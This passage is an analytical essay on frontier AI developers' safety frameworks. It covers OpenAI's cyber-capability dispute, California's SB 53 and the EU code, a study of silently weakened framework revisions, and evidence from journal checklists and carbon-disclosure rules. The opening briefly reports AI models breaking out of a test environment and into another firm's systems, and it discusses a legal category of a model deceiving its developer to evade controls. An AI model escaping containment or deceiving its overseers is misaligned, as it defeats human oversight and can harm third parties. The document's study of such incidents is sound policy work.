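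The incident also led to a dispute over whether the models had reached Critical, the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI promises to halt further development. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the break-in but acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. The definition might require the models to exploit a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models were Critical, but promised a technical report after its review.

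SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Most of its definitions of a "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a material increase in catastrophic risk. A model that breaks out of a test environment without deceiving anyone might not meet any of these definitions.

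OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, describes a LinkedIn post of 21 August in which the company made two main requests. It asked the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to impose stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Both requests concern the procedures developers must follow. The article mentions no request for a capability threshold set by the state, so OpenAI could apparently still choose its own.

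Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a smaller competitor would find such costs harder to bear. In 2025 OpenAI made much the same argument against state rules when it wrote to California's governor that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young companies often could not.

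The moat argument is weaker than it sounds as long as SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It would be stronger if California lowered that limit, which Kimura considered possible. He also accepted that the rules might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI. A third motive is at least as likely. OpenAI had already started paying for these safeguards, and a legal duty would make its large competitors pay too.

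### Do legal consequences make the words vaguer?

Legal enforcement should make developers take their own commitments more seriously, but it also gives them a reason to choose wording that nobody can prove they violated. Some evidence of both effects has appeared since January 2026, though it comes from only a few companies.

The dispute itself is the clearest sign that developers' own terms now have consequences. In February, the claim that OpenAI had ignored one cell of a table was an allegation of illegal conduct, whereas a year earlier it would have been a complaint about a broken promise. The company had to explain its interpretation and say what evidence it had about autonomy. But it kept the model on the market, and there is no evidence that it added the disputed safeguards in response.

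Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in August OpenAI paused some internal work on an upcoming model, Astra, after the model reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. The work was to resume once OpenAI had put stronger security controls in place. The Preparedness Framework prescribes a similar but broader halt, covering all further development. This is a rare case in which a developer's own threshold seems to have slowed it down. The law may have contributed, but OpenAI's models had just broken into another firm, so the company had plenty of other reasons to be careful.

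#### Separate documents for the law

The evidence for vaguer wording comes mainly from documents that developers wrote to satisfy the new laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes itself as the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI also maintains its Preparedness Framework, which can go beyond what the law requires. The two documents describe cyber ability in nearly the same words but set out different responses to it.

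| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | High: lists security controls, safeguards against misuse and safeguards against misalignment | Tier 2: lists no specific safeguards |
| Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Critical: halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3: lists no specific response |
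| General rule | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" |

The sentence at the centre of the February dispute has no counterpart in the legal document. If that document is the one the state enforces, the Midas Project could not base the same complaint about a new model on a missing safeguard. It would have to argue that the remaining risk was unacceptable, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The Preparedness Framework would still carry some legal weight, because SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them.

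The EU's demand for quantifiable tiers has not led developers to publish numbers either. OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds" but defines them with phrases such as "substantial capability uplift". It sets test scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a tier, but does not publish them in the document. The AI Office receives the full framework and may see figures that the public cannot.

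Anthropic similarly published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, according to Gallagher, instead of using its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy to comply. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a party to the OpenAI dispute, but anyone can compare OpenAI's two documents and see the same pattern.

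Two months later Anthropic also dropped a commitment to pause from the voluntary policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged the company to restore it and to replace the policy's qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. The law is not an obvious cause of the change. Anthropic had already kept the policy out of its legal filing, and its chief scientist blamed competitors who were "blazing ahead". Even without a law behind it, a strict promise can evidently create pressure to declare that models lack the relevant abilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "enormous" pressure of this kind, though he did not think Anthropic had given in.

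Companies can have innocent reasons to write a separate legal document. SB 53 and the EU code define risk differently from the companies' own policies, and a company might keep its voluntary policy more ambitious if a mistake in it could not lead to a lawsuit. The new laws have also added content. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but one of the four risks in its legal document is "harmful manipulation", which the EU code covers. The section on that risk has little substance so far. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

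#### What precision costs

A numerical limit is easier to enforce than a phrase such as "acceptable levels", which makes it riskier for a company to adopt. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a coding model, which was its only available argument because the score was clearly above the limit. Under SB 53, a company in that position might have to make that argument in court.

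The extra fine that a company can expect from writing a precise rule is roughly

*q* × (*a* − *b*) × *F*

where *q* is the chance that it breaks the rule, *a* and *b* are the chances that a court then penalises it under precise and vague wording, and *F* is the fine. Suppose *q* is 10%, *a* is 80% and *b* is 10%. With California's maximum of $1 million, precision costs the company $70,000. At the revenue of about $20 billion a year that Gallagher gives for Anthropic in early 2026, the company earned that in about two minutes. It would earn the full $1 million in less than half an hour.

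The fine is therefore too small to deter much or to explain much of the vagueness. Bad publicity, private lawsuits and the caution of company lawyers probably matter more. The EU's fines are much larger. For a company with that revenue, 3% of turnover is $600 million, and on the same assumptions precision would cost $42 million. A larger fine makes a clear promise more expensive to break, which also makes a vague one more attractive to write.

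Lawmakers could avoid this by setting the minimum content themselves, as the EU code partly does with its risk tiers. According to Gallagher, Dean Ball considers it a strength that SB 53 is not prescriptive, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical rules, but points out that companies do not write the accounting rules they are audited against. In the United States, an independent board writes those rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. AI has no such board. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

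## Can readers tell when a developer changes its commitments?

A developer that writes its own terms can change them, as OpenAI could have done before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The terms therefore restrain the developer only if somebody notices the change. Suppose a company promises to test its models for cyber risk every three months, then changes this to "regularly". A bank that read the first version will keep assuming the tests are quarterly unless the company tells it about the change or someone at the bank compares the two versions.

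Stelling and colleagues scored each framework at one point in time and could say little about how most of the frameworks had changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) was the first study to measure revisions systematically. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and any explanations the developers had published for their revisions. Seven developers had issued more than one version, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions in detail.

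### What counts as a silent change

Zhu broke each framework into commitments, statements in which the developer promises, however weakly, to do something. Zhu then looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version, and for commitments that were new in that version. This produced 710 entries. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how firmly the developer is bound, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not.

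For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about it.

| Classification | Example | The developer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | In 2026 Meta changed its response to a "high" risk from not releasing the model to releasing it with safeguards | Meta listed exactly this change |
| Partly announced | In 2026 Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve | Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" |
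| Silent | In 2025 OpenAI turned a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access into a discretionary clause on outside evaluation | None of OpenAI's twelve listed changes covered it |

The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. The strict form treats partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient form does not:

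strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account. They contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced:

strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 252 / 392 ≈ 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 ≈ 30%

The strict rate matters most to a reader who relies on the account alone. A reader willing to open both versions once they know where to look would miss less, and the lenient rate is closer to what they would miss.

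Both rates leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions, containing another 88 material changes. Counting all of those changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. In a June 2026 revision, xAI replaced its 50% limit on the MASK lying test with a general, non-numerical criterion for acceptable risk.

The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. If a developer rewrites a paragraph containing three promises without saying so, that counts as three silent changes. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation by section, counting a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

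### Most changed commitments got weaker

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
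| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Across all twelve revisions, Zhu counted 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or to a list of recommendations. Zhu counted a change as weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, which raises the figure slightly. Without these mixed changes, it is 70%.

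The 75% also excludes 173 new commitments. If each counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up only 48% of all changes. The evidence therefore shows that developers usually loosened the existing commitments they changed, but not that the frameworks became weaker overall. Meta's revision, for example, added 57 commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 11.

Developers were also less open about weakenings than strengthenings. Under the strict form, 130 of 187 weakenings were silent (70%), compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions, though four of those contained four or fewer strengthenings. In the clearest case, Google DeepMind's move from version 2.0 to 3.0, the company fully announced three of its seven strengthenings and none of its 17 weakenings.

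Under the lenient form the gap almost disappears, since 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Developers pointed readers to the topic of a weakening about as often as to the topic of a strengthening, but they left out the direction of the change more often for weakenings. Microsoft's "adjusting" is typical, because a reader could as easily have guessed that the reviews would become more frequent.

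#### How reliable are the counts?

One of Anthropic's Claude models first coded the documents under rules that Zhu wrote. Zhu then settled the doubtful cases, and no other person coded the documents independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on the direction of the changes. They agreed much less on which changes the developer had announced, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

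Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced. But an earlier recheck of 249 disputed entries shows that whether a change is classified as partly announced or silent can change too. The recheck lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is safer to quote.

Anthropic's two revisions account for 42% of the changes behind these rates, and Anthropic also makes the models used for the coding. There is no sign that this biased the results in its favour. Without Anthropic's changes, the share of weakenings would fall from 75% to 67%. Zhu has published every code with the passages it is based on, so readers can check individual cases.

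### Google DeepMind's missing "2x"

In February 2025, Google DeepMind set its threshold for research acceleration at a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September it removed the word "can", the 2x example and the dates, leaving a model that "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

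In the company's post about the revision, Flynn and colleagues wrote that they had "sharpened" the definitions of its capability levels to identify the most critical threats. Zhu classed the change as partly announced because readers would learn that definitions had changed, but not that this definition no longer had a number.

Google DeepMind's "2x" was only an example, but it was the only number in the definition. The dates also mattered because they fixed the baseline. If AI progress speeds up by 19% a year for four years, it ends up twice as fast as it was at the start, but only 19% faster than the year before. Measured against 2020–2024, that might be a clear case of substantial acceleration. "Historical rates" lets the company choose a later baseline, against which the same acceleration looks modest.

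There is a reasonable case for dropping "can". In the new version, Google DeepMind says it may judge this threshold partly from its own record of progress, which can only cover what models have already done. But under the old wording, a model able to accelerate research could reach the threshold before anyone had used it to do so.

The edit also somewhat reduced convergence in the industry. Anthropic's 2026 policy uses a doubling of progress, measured against 2018–2024, so the two companies could have had nearly the same threshold. A number gives outsiders something definite to follow. Zinner reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold before announcing that it had. People can dispute whether progress has doubled, but it is hard even to begin that argument about a word like "substantially". When Google DeepMind revised its framework again in April 2026, it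 included a list of six changes for the first time but did not restore the number.

### Anthropic's rewrite of its policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which it called a "comprehensive rewrite". Although this was the policy's largest revision, Anthropic published an explanation but no redline (a copy marked up to show every edit). It had published a redline with version 2.2 and has published one with each version since 3.0.

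The best-known change was to the commitment to pause training. Under version 2.2, if a model in training matched one that required stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. Version 3.0 promises a delay if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

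Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened commitments that bound it alone. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't establish that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. This uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to provide the safeguards more capable models would need. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

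Anthropic considered defining the higher safeguards so that it could comply easily, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose. It also said that earlier versions of the policy had led it to develop better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content to meet its own standard. This is Anthropic's assessment of itself, but it is one of the few direct claims that a developer's own threshold changed what it built.

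Outsiders disagreed about the revision. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research group GovAI, argued that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, but raised the concern that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors did not make similar commitments. The employee accepted that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding.

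People could have this argument because Anthropic had announced the main change. Other changes were much harder to find. Of the 86 that Zhu counted, 58 were silent under the strict form and 27 under the lenient form, although Anthropic's account ran to about 14,000 words. For example:

- Anthropic no longer promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Its account did not mention this.
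- Its commitments on security audits survived only in a separate compliance document, in more general terms. The account did not direct readers there.
- It had promised a full assessment when a model became notably more capable, or after six months of accumulated improvements. It announced that it would publish risk reports every three to six months, but not that these triggers had gone.

Anthropic had previously loosened a promise to pause, with less explanation. In its first policy, the company committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In the October 2024 version, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of the revision.

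### Why would weakenings be quieter?

Change logs may leave things out innocently, because the people who write them describe the revision as they understood it. They may remember the themes they discussed, such as "less prescriptive safeguards", without noticing each promise that changed as a result. Zhu compares this to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, in which specialisation kept any one part of the organisation from seeing the whole problem. This would explain why a third of all changes were only partly announced, but not why weakenings went unannounced more often than strengthenings.

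Decoupling predicts that difference, because an organisation that wants to look responsible will describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu thinks the results fit decoupling better, but does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write a change log may simply be proud of the new measures they worked on. In the lenient figures, developers mentioned the topic about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings. This limits how much decoupling can explain, since a company trying to conceal its weakenings would presumably avoid the subject. Vague or flattering descriptions seem to be a bigger part of the problem than omission.

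### A duty to list each change

California already requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, and the EU code requires a change log that explains how and why the framework changed. A general description can satisfy both. In March 2026, for instance, Anthropic recorded that it had revised the risk tiers in its compliance framework "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers can see the reason given and where to look, but not whether any tier became harder to reach. They cannot check this themselves because the earlier versions are no longer on the site that hosts the document.

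Zhu proposes an *enumeration duty*. Developers would have to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. Google DeepMind's entry might have read: "Research acceleration: removed the example of 2x, replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with historical rates, and limited the threshold to models already used for this purpose. Weaker." Meta's entry on high-risk models shows that a company can admit in one line that it weakened a commitment.

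There is little evidence that lists work better than prose. Revisions with an itemised log had a strict rate of 61%, compared with 70% for those with a narrative account, but with only eight revisions that difference could easily be chance. Accounts with more items tended to have lower strict rates, but this may have little to do with how thoroughly they covered the changes. Microsoft and OpenAI both published about one item for every 3.5 material changes, yet their strict rates were 86% and 57%. An itemised log probably helps only if its items describe individual commitments.

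Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, and it would certainly show every edit. Anthropic described the move from version 3.0 to 3.1 as two minor updates that did not significantly change the substance, plus some smaller edits. Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline marked all five, but the written summaries did not disclose two of them under the strict form. However, a redline doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones, and no text from Anthropic said whether those two changes strengthened or weakened a commitment. After a full rewrite, few people could follow the redline at all. Readers would therefore need both a list of the important changes and a redline to check it against.

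Old versions have to stay available as well. Zhu had to recover 14 of the documents from the Internet Archive and could not retrieve three others. Developers had also replaced nine files without giving them a new version number. Most of these edits were trivial, but in one, in March 2025, Meta narrowed its framework to exclude models that only match the most capable ones available. A duty that applied only to new version numbers would not have covered this change.

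Anthropic keeps a better record for some of its less binding promises. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), a page of former safety goals, lists each goal's original wording, the date the company set it, and what became of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes a section on how the scaling policy had changed since the previous report.

Listing changes would spare regulators and critics from rereading a framework each time a company revises it, but it would not stop a developer from weakening a commitment. It might also encourage vague commitments that developers can reinterpret without changing a word. The EU's AI Office could introduce the practice without a new law, because signatories to the code must already send it each update within five business days.

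## What do controlled studies show about required reporting forms?

Zhu could compare two versions of a company's framework, but nobody can observe the same developer with and without a reporting form over the same period. The effect of a form is the difference between what a developer did after completing it and what it would have done otherwise. Researchers have to use a substitute for the missing case, usually another developer that had no form or the same developer at an earlier date, and both are poor substitutes in frontier AI.

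Other developers are a poor comparison because they chose not to report. Suppose careful developers delay 30% of their risky releases and careless ones 10%, with or without a form, and only the careful ones volunteer to complete it. In general,

observed difference = effect of the form + difference that already existed

A researcher would see a difference of 20 percentage points here, although the form had no effect. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with a voluntary scheme for reporting greenhouse gas emissions, because its members choose whether to join. AI developers also choose which models to cover and how much to write, so even the amount they report may reflect how careful they already were.

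Comparing a developer with its own past does not isolate the effect of a reporting form, because between early 2025 and late 2026 developers also became subject to new EU and Californian laws and released much more capable models. OpenAI's pause in work on Astra, for example, had several possible causes. Data protection impact assessments are hard to evaluate for the same reason. The Hugging Face experiment had a comparison group, but it measured downloads rather than what developers did.

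Other fields offer better tests because a scientific journal can send a form to some authors and not others, and a national reporting law covers companies in one country but not similar companies across the border.

### A randomised trial at PLOS ONE

Papers on animal experiments often leave out basic facts, such as whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random. The ARRIVE guidelines, published in 2010, list what these papers should report. Many journals endorsed them, but endorsement alone seems to have done little. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* (Leung, Rousseau-Blass and colleagues, 2018) compared 236 papers from 2009 and 2015. The average share of items that papers fully reported rose from 55% to 61% in five journals that endorsed the guidelines, and from 52% to 60% in two that did not.

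Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether asking authors to complete a checklist would improve compliance with the ARRIVE reporting guidelines. They randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE between March and June 2015. For 845, the journal asked authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist and give the page where each item appeared. It handled the other 844 as usual. Authors, academic editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial.

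The journal told authors that their manuscript could not advance without the checklist, but it let the manuscript through if they ignored a second request. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

The journal accepted 332 papers from the checklist group and 340 from the other group. (The trial's abstract gives the total as 762, but these figures add up to 672.) Trained assessors judged each paper on 38 subitems without knowing which group it was in. No paper complied fully. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant subitems in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other.

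Only one subitem clearly improved, the description of animal husbandry, such as lighting, temperature and food. It was adequate in 74.1% of papers with the checklist and 52.1% without it. In 38 comparisons, about two would pass the usual 5% test by chance, but the husbandry result was still very unlikely to be due to chance after Hair and colleagues corrected for this.

Husbandry was probably among the easiest items to fix, because a laboratory usually knows what it fed its animals and rarely has a reason to hide it. A researcher who did not calculate a sample size before the experiment cannot do so afterwards. Because the request came after the work was finished, it could improve only the description of the experiment.

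Hair and colleagues designed the trial to detect large improvements, such as a rise from 30% to 50% on a single subitem, so it could have missed smaller ones. The checklist group reported randomisation more often, but the subitem for randomisation also covered blinding, which did not improve. Hair and colleagues did not test randomisation alone for significance, although a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. Sample size calculations were about twice as common with the checklist but still rare, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The request also increased the median time that manuscripts spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

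### The checklist at Nature journals

In May 2013, the Nature journals began requiring life science authors to complete a checklist when they revised a manuscript. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared 443 articles published in these journals before and after the change with 436 articles on similar topics from other publishers. The comparison articles came from many journals, most often PLOS ONE, and about half appeared within two months of the Nature article they were matched to.

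The main outcome was the share of animal studies that addressed all four items in the table below. At the Nature journals, the share rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189, or 16.4%. In the other journals, it was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after.

An article could comply by stating that the researchers had not taken a precaution. The table therefore shows results both for articles that addressed an item, whether or not the precaution was taken, and for those that reported taking it. The last column gives the PLOS ONE results for comparison. The two studies scored articles a little differently, so the changes are more comparable than the levels.

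| Item | Nature journals: addressed, before and after | Nature journals: precaution reported, before and after | PLOS ONE trial: without and with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning animals to groups at random | 10%, 68% | 2%, 11% (described the method) | 29%, 42% |
| Blinding (hiding which animals got the treatment) | 6%, 63% | 4%, 23% | 19%, 19% |
| Calculating the sample size in advance | 4%, 64% | 2%, 15% | 4%, 8% |
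| Saying whether they excluded any animals | 14%, 31% | Not applicable | 13%, 14% |

The checklist seems to have made authors much more candid, which is useful because readers can give less weight to an experiment they know was not blinded. It is less clear that researchers became more careful. Some of the rise in reported blinding from 4% to 23% could come from researchers who had always blinded their experiments but never mentioned it.

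One result for cell experiments comes closer to showing that researchers changed their conduct. The share of Nature articles reporting a recent test for mycoplasma, bacteria that often contaminate laboratory cells, rose from 1% to 26%, while it stayed at 1% in the other journals. A laboratory can run this test while revising a paper, so some researchers may have run it because they were asked about it, but nobody recorded how many of the tests were new.

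It is also unclear how strictly editors enforced the checklist. The researchers did not see the completed forms, so they could not tell whether editors had accepted gaps or had judged the articles more leniently than the assessors did. They did report considerable investment in designing the checklist and working with authors to complete it.

### Why did one checklist do better?

On the same four items, 0.9% of papers in the PLOS ONE trial's checklist group complied fully, compared with 1.5% of the trial's other papers. The trial's tougher target therefore does not explain the contrast.

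Checking is the most plausible explanation for the difference between the Nature and PLOS ONE results. Hair and colleagues point out that the Nature checklist was part of an organisation-wide effort with substantial editorial involvement, while PLOS ONE only sent a request. They also cite earlier research in which assessing manuscripts against reporting guidelines during peer review improved them. Authors' own answers are evidently not enough, since another team that examined six clinical trials found that the checklist matched the published article in only one.

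Timing may matter too, because an author revising a paper for Nature is close to a publication worth some extra work, while an author who has just submitted to PLOS ONE may still be rejected. But accounts differ on when Nature asked for its checklist. Han, Olonisakin and colleagues (2017), in *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, confirmed with Nature's editors that authors had to complete the checklist before peer review and update it with each revision. They compared 80 articles in Nature and Cell, which had no checklist, and found that reporting of randomisation, blinding and sample size improved at least three times as much at Nature.

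The Nature checklist was also shorter, with 10 items. Hair and colleagues think fewer items are generally better because a journal can then concentrate on the most important ones. Authors may also try harder for a more prestigious journal. The Nature study was not randomised, so another change there in 2013 could have contributed to the result.

All these differences occurred together, and neither study isolates the effect of any one, so a regulator could not conclude that cutting a form from 38 questions to 10 would work if nobody checked the answers. Both studies also measured what researchers wrote, and a better-written paper can still describe a badly designed experiment.

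### When companies had to publish their emissions

Carbon reporting is a better test of conduct because researchers can measure whether a company pollutes less. Since October 2013, UK regulations have required listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, without requiring any reduction. Downar and colleagues compared 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies elsewhere in Europe between 2009 and 2018.

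Large industrial plants also report their emissions to the EU's carbon trading system, where accredited outsiders verify the figures. These figures gave the researchers a consistent measure for both groups before and after the rule, so they did not have to rely on the annual reports.

The UK companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others. Emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10%, so the companies were not just producing less. Their gross margins did not change significantly.

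Most of the underlying information was already public. Anyone could look up a plant's emissions in the EU register, and more than two-thirds of the UK companies already took part in the voluntary reporting scheme. The new rule required a company-wide total in a document that directors had to approve and investors were likely to read. Making known facts more prominent may have been enough to prompt some action.

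The gap between the two groups appeared immediately but lasted only two years. Its estimated size also depends on the researchers' choices. In a 2020 version of the paper, Downar and colleagues estimated a reduction of 14% to 18%. In the published version, treating plant shutdowns as responses to the rule would raise the estimated reduction to about a quarter. The same regulations introduced other environmental reporting, which may have contributed to the reduction. The researchers also had no data on plants outside Europe, where companies might have moved their emissions.

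From 2010, a US programme required more than 6,200 industrial facilities to measure their greenhouse gas emissions and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA first published the figures in January 2012, so researchers can separate the effects of reporting to a regulator from those of publication. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compares these facilities with Canadian ones, many of which had been disclosing their emissions for years.

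After publication, the US facilities' emissions fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones. Tomar found no significant change while only the EPA could see the figures. This result is less certain because Tomar had to estimate emissions from before 2010 using carbon monoxide data. It is compatible with anything from a 3% fall to an 11% rise.

Tomar attributes the reductions to managers learning from other facilities. A plant's rank among its peers predicted how much it later cut its emissions, but only when Tomar calculated the rank from figures that were public at the time. Reductions were also larger in states whose senators supported climate legislation, which suggests that companies wanted to avoid stricter rules. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public. The most important readers of the disclosures may have been competitors' engineers, whereas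 in the disclosure cycle that Shen and colleagues describe, outside readers push a company to improve.

The US figures are weaker evidence of what facilities did than the European ones because US facilities certified their own reports. The EPA ran electronic checks and could impose fines, but it had taken no enforcement action. Some of the apparent fall could reflect more favourable accounting. Tomar considers this unlikely because facilities would also have had to misreport other pollutants under a separate programme.

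### What carries over to frontier AI?

The PLOS ONE result probably applies best to AI. Busy people answer the easy questions on a form that nobody checks, whether they study mice or train AI models. In model cards, developers similarly describe training far more often than limitations. Failing to check is harder to justify in AI, though. PLOS ONE was publishing around 5,000 animal studies a year, while the Hiroshima process received 31 reports in its latest round, few enough for a small team to read every one closely.

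The carbon results are the best evidence that reporting without a limit can change conduct, but they are harder to apply to AI. Companies report emissions in a common unit, tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, using established methods. For this reason, Downar and colleagues call greenhouse gases a relative exception among environmental and social topics. The studies therefore test reporting without a binding limit, but not reporting before a technical standard is ready. An AI developer could report its energy use similarly, but there is no equivalent unit for the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The carbon results are also harder to apply because the European plants already had to pay for their emissions through the trading system.

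Without an agreed method, a developer can also improve its figures more easily, because it can choose a test on which its model looks safer. A factory that must measure its emissions by set rules can lower its figures only by burning less fuel or breaking the rules.

AI developers could still learn from their competitors. OpenAI has already modelled some of its reports on Anthropic's. But US facilities often had to publish figures for individual boilers and furnaces, and an engineer can learn more from those than from a company total. AI developers may be unwilling to publish equally detailed accounts of their safeguards, since attackers could use them too.

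Tomar's finding about private reporting raises a concern for California's law and the EU code, under which authorities receive some documents that the public does not. Sending these documents may change little if the authorities only file them. However, the EPA programme was mainly meant to inform future policy, whereas the European Commission can order a developer to recall a model. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about what the Commission reads.

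An average reduction across companies also helps less in AI than it does with emissions. Climate damage depends on total emissions, so an 8% cut helps even if some companies do nothing. A single AI model could cause a catastrophe, so a form that made eleven developers more careful might do little to reduce the risk from the twelfth.

The small number of developers would also make a trial like the one at PLOS ONE very hard to interpret. Suppose a regulator gave a new form to six of twelve developers at random, and four of those six then added a safety test, compared with one of the other six. If the same five developers would have added the test anyway, there would be a 12% chance of a split at least this favourable to the form. The regulator could get a larger sample by randomising model releases instead of companies. But staff who had to answer a question about one model would probably remember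 it when they tested later models, including those not assigned the form.

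## How should early terms and templates be designed and checked?

A vocabulary is easy to change while only engineers use it. Once a law refers to a term, companies design their products around what the term covers, and a poorly drawn definition becomes hard to change. Regulators have already faced this problem with self-driving cars.

### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, published its levels of driving automation in J3016 in 2014. The levels describe how the car and the person divide the work of driving.

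| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or brakes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, ready to take over at any moment |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and can stop safely by itself | Need not take over |
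| 5 | Drives wherever a human driver could | Need not take over |

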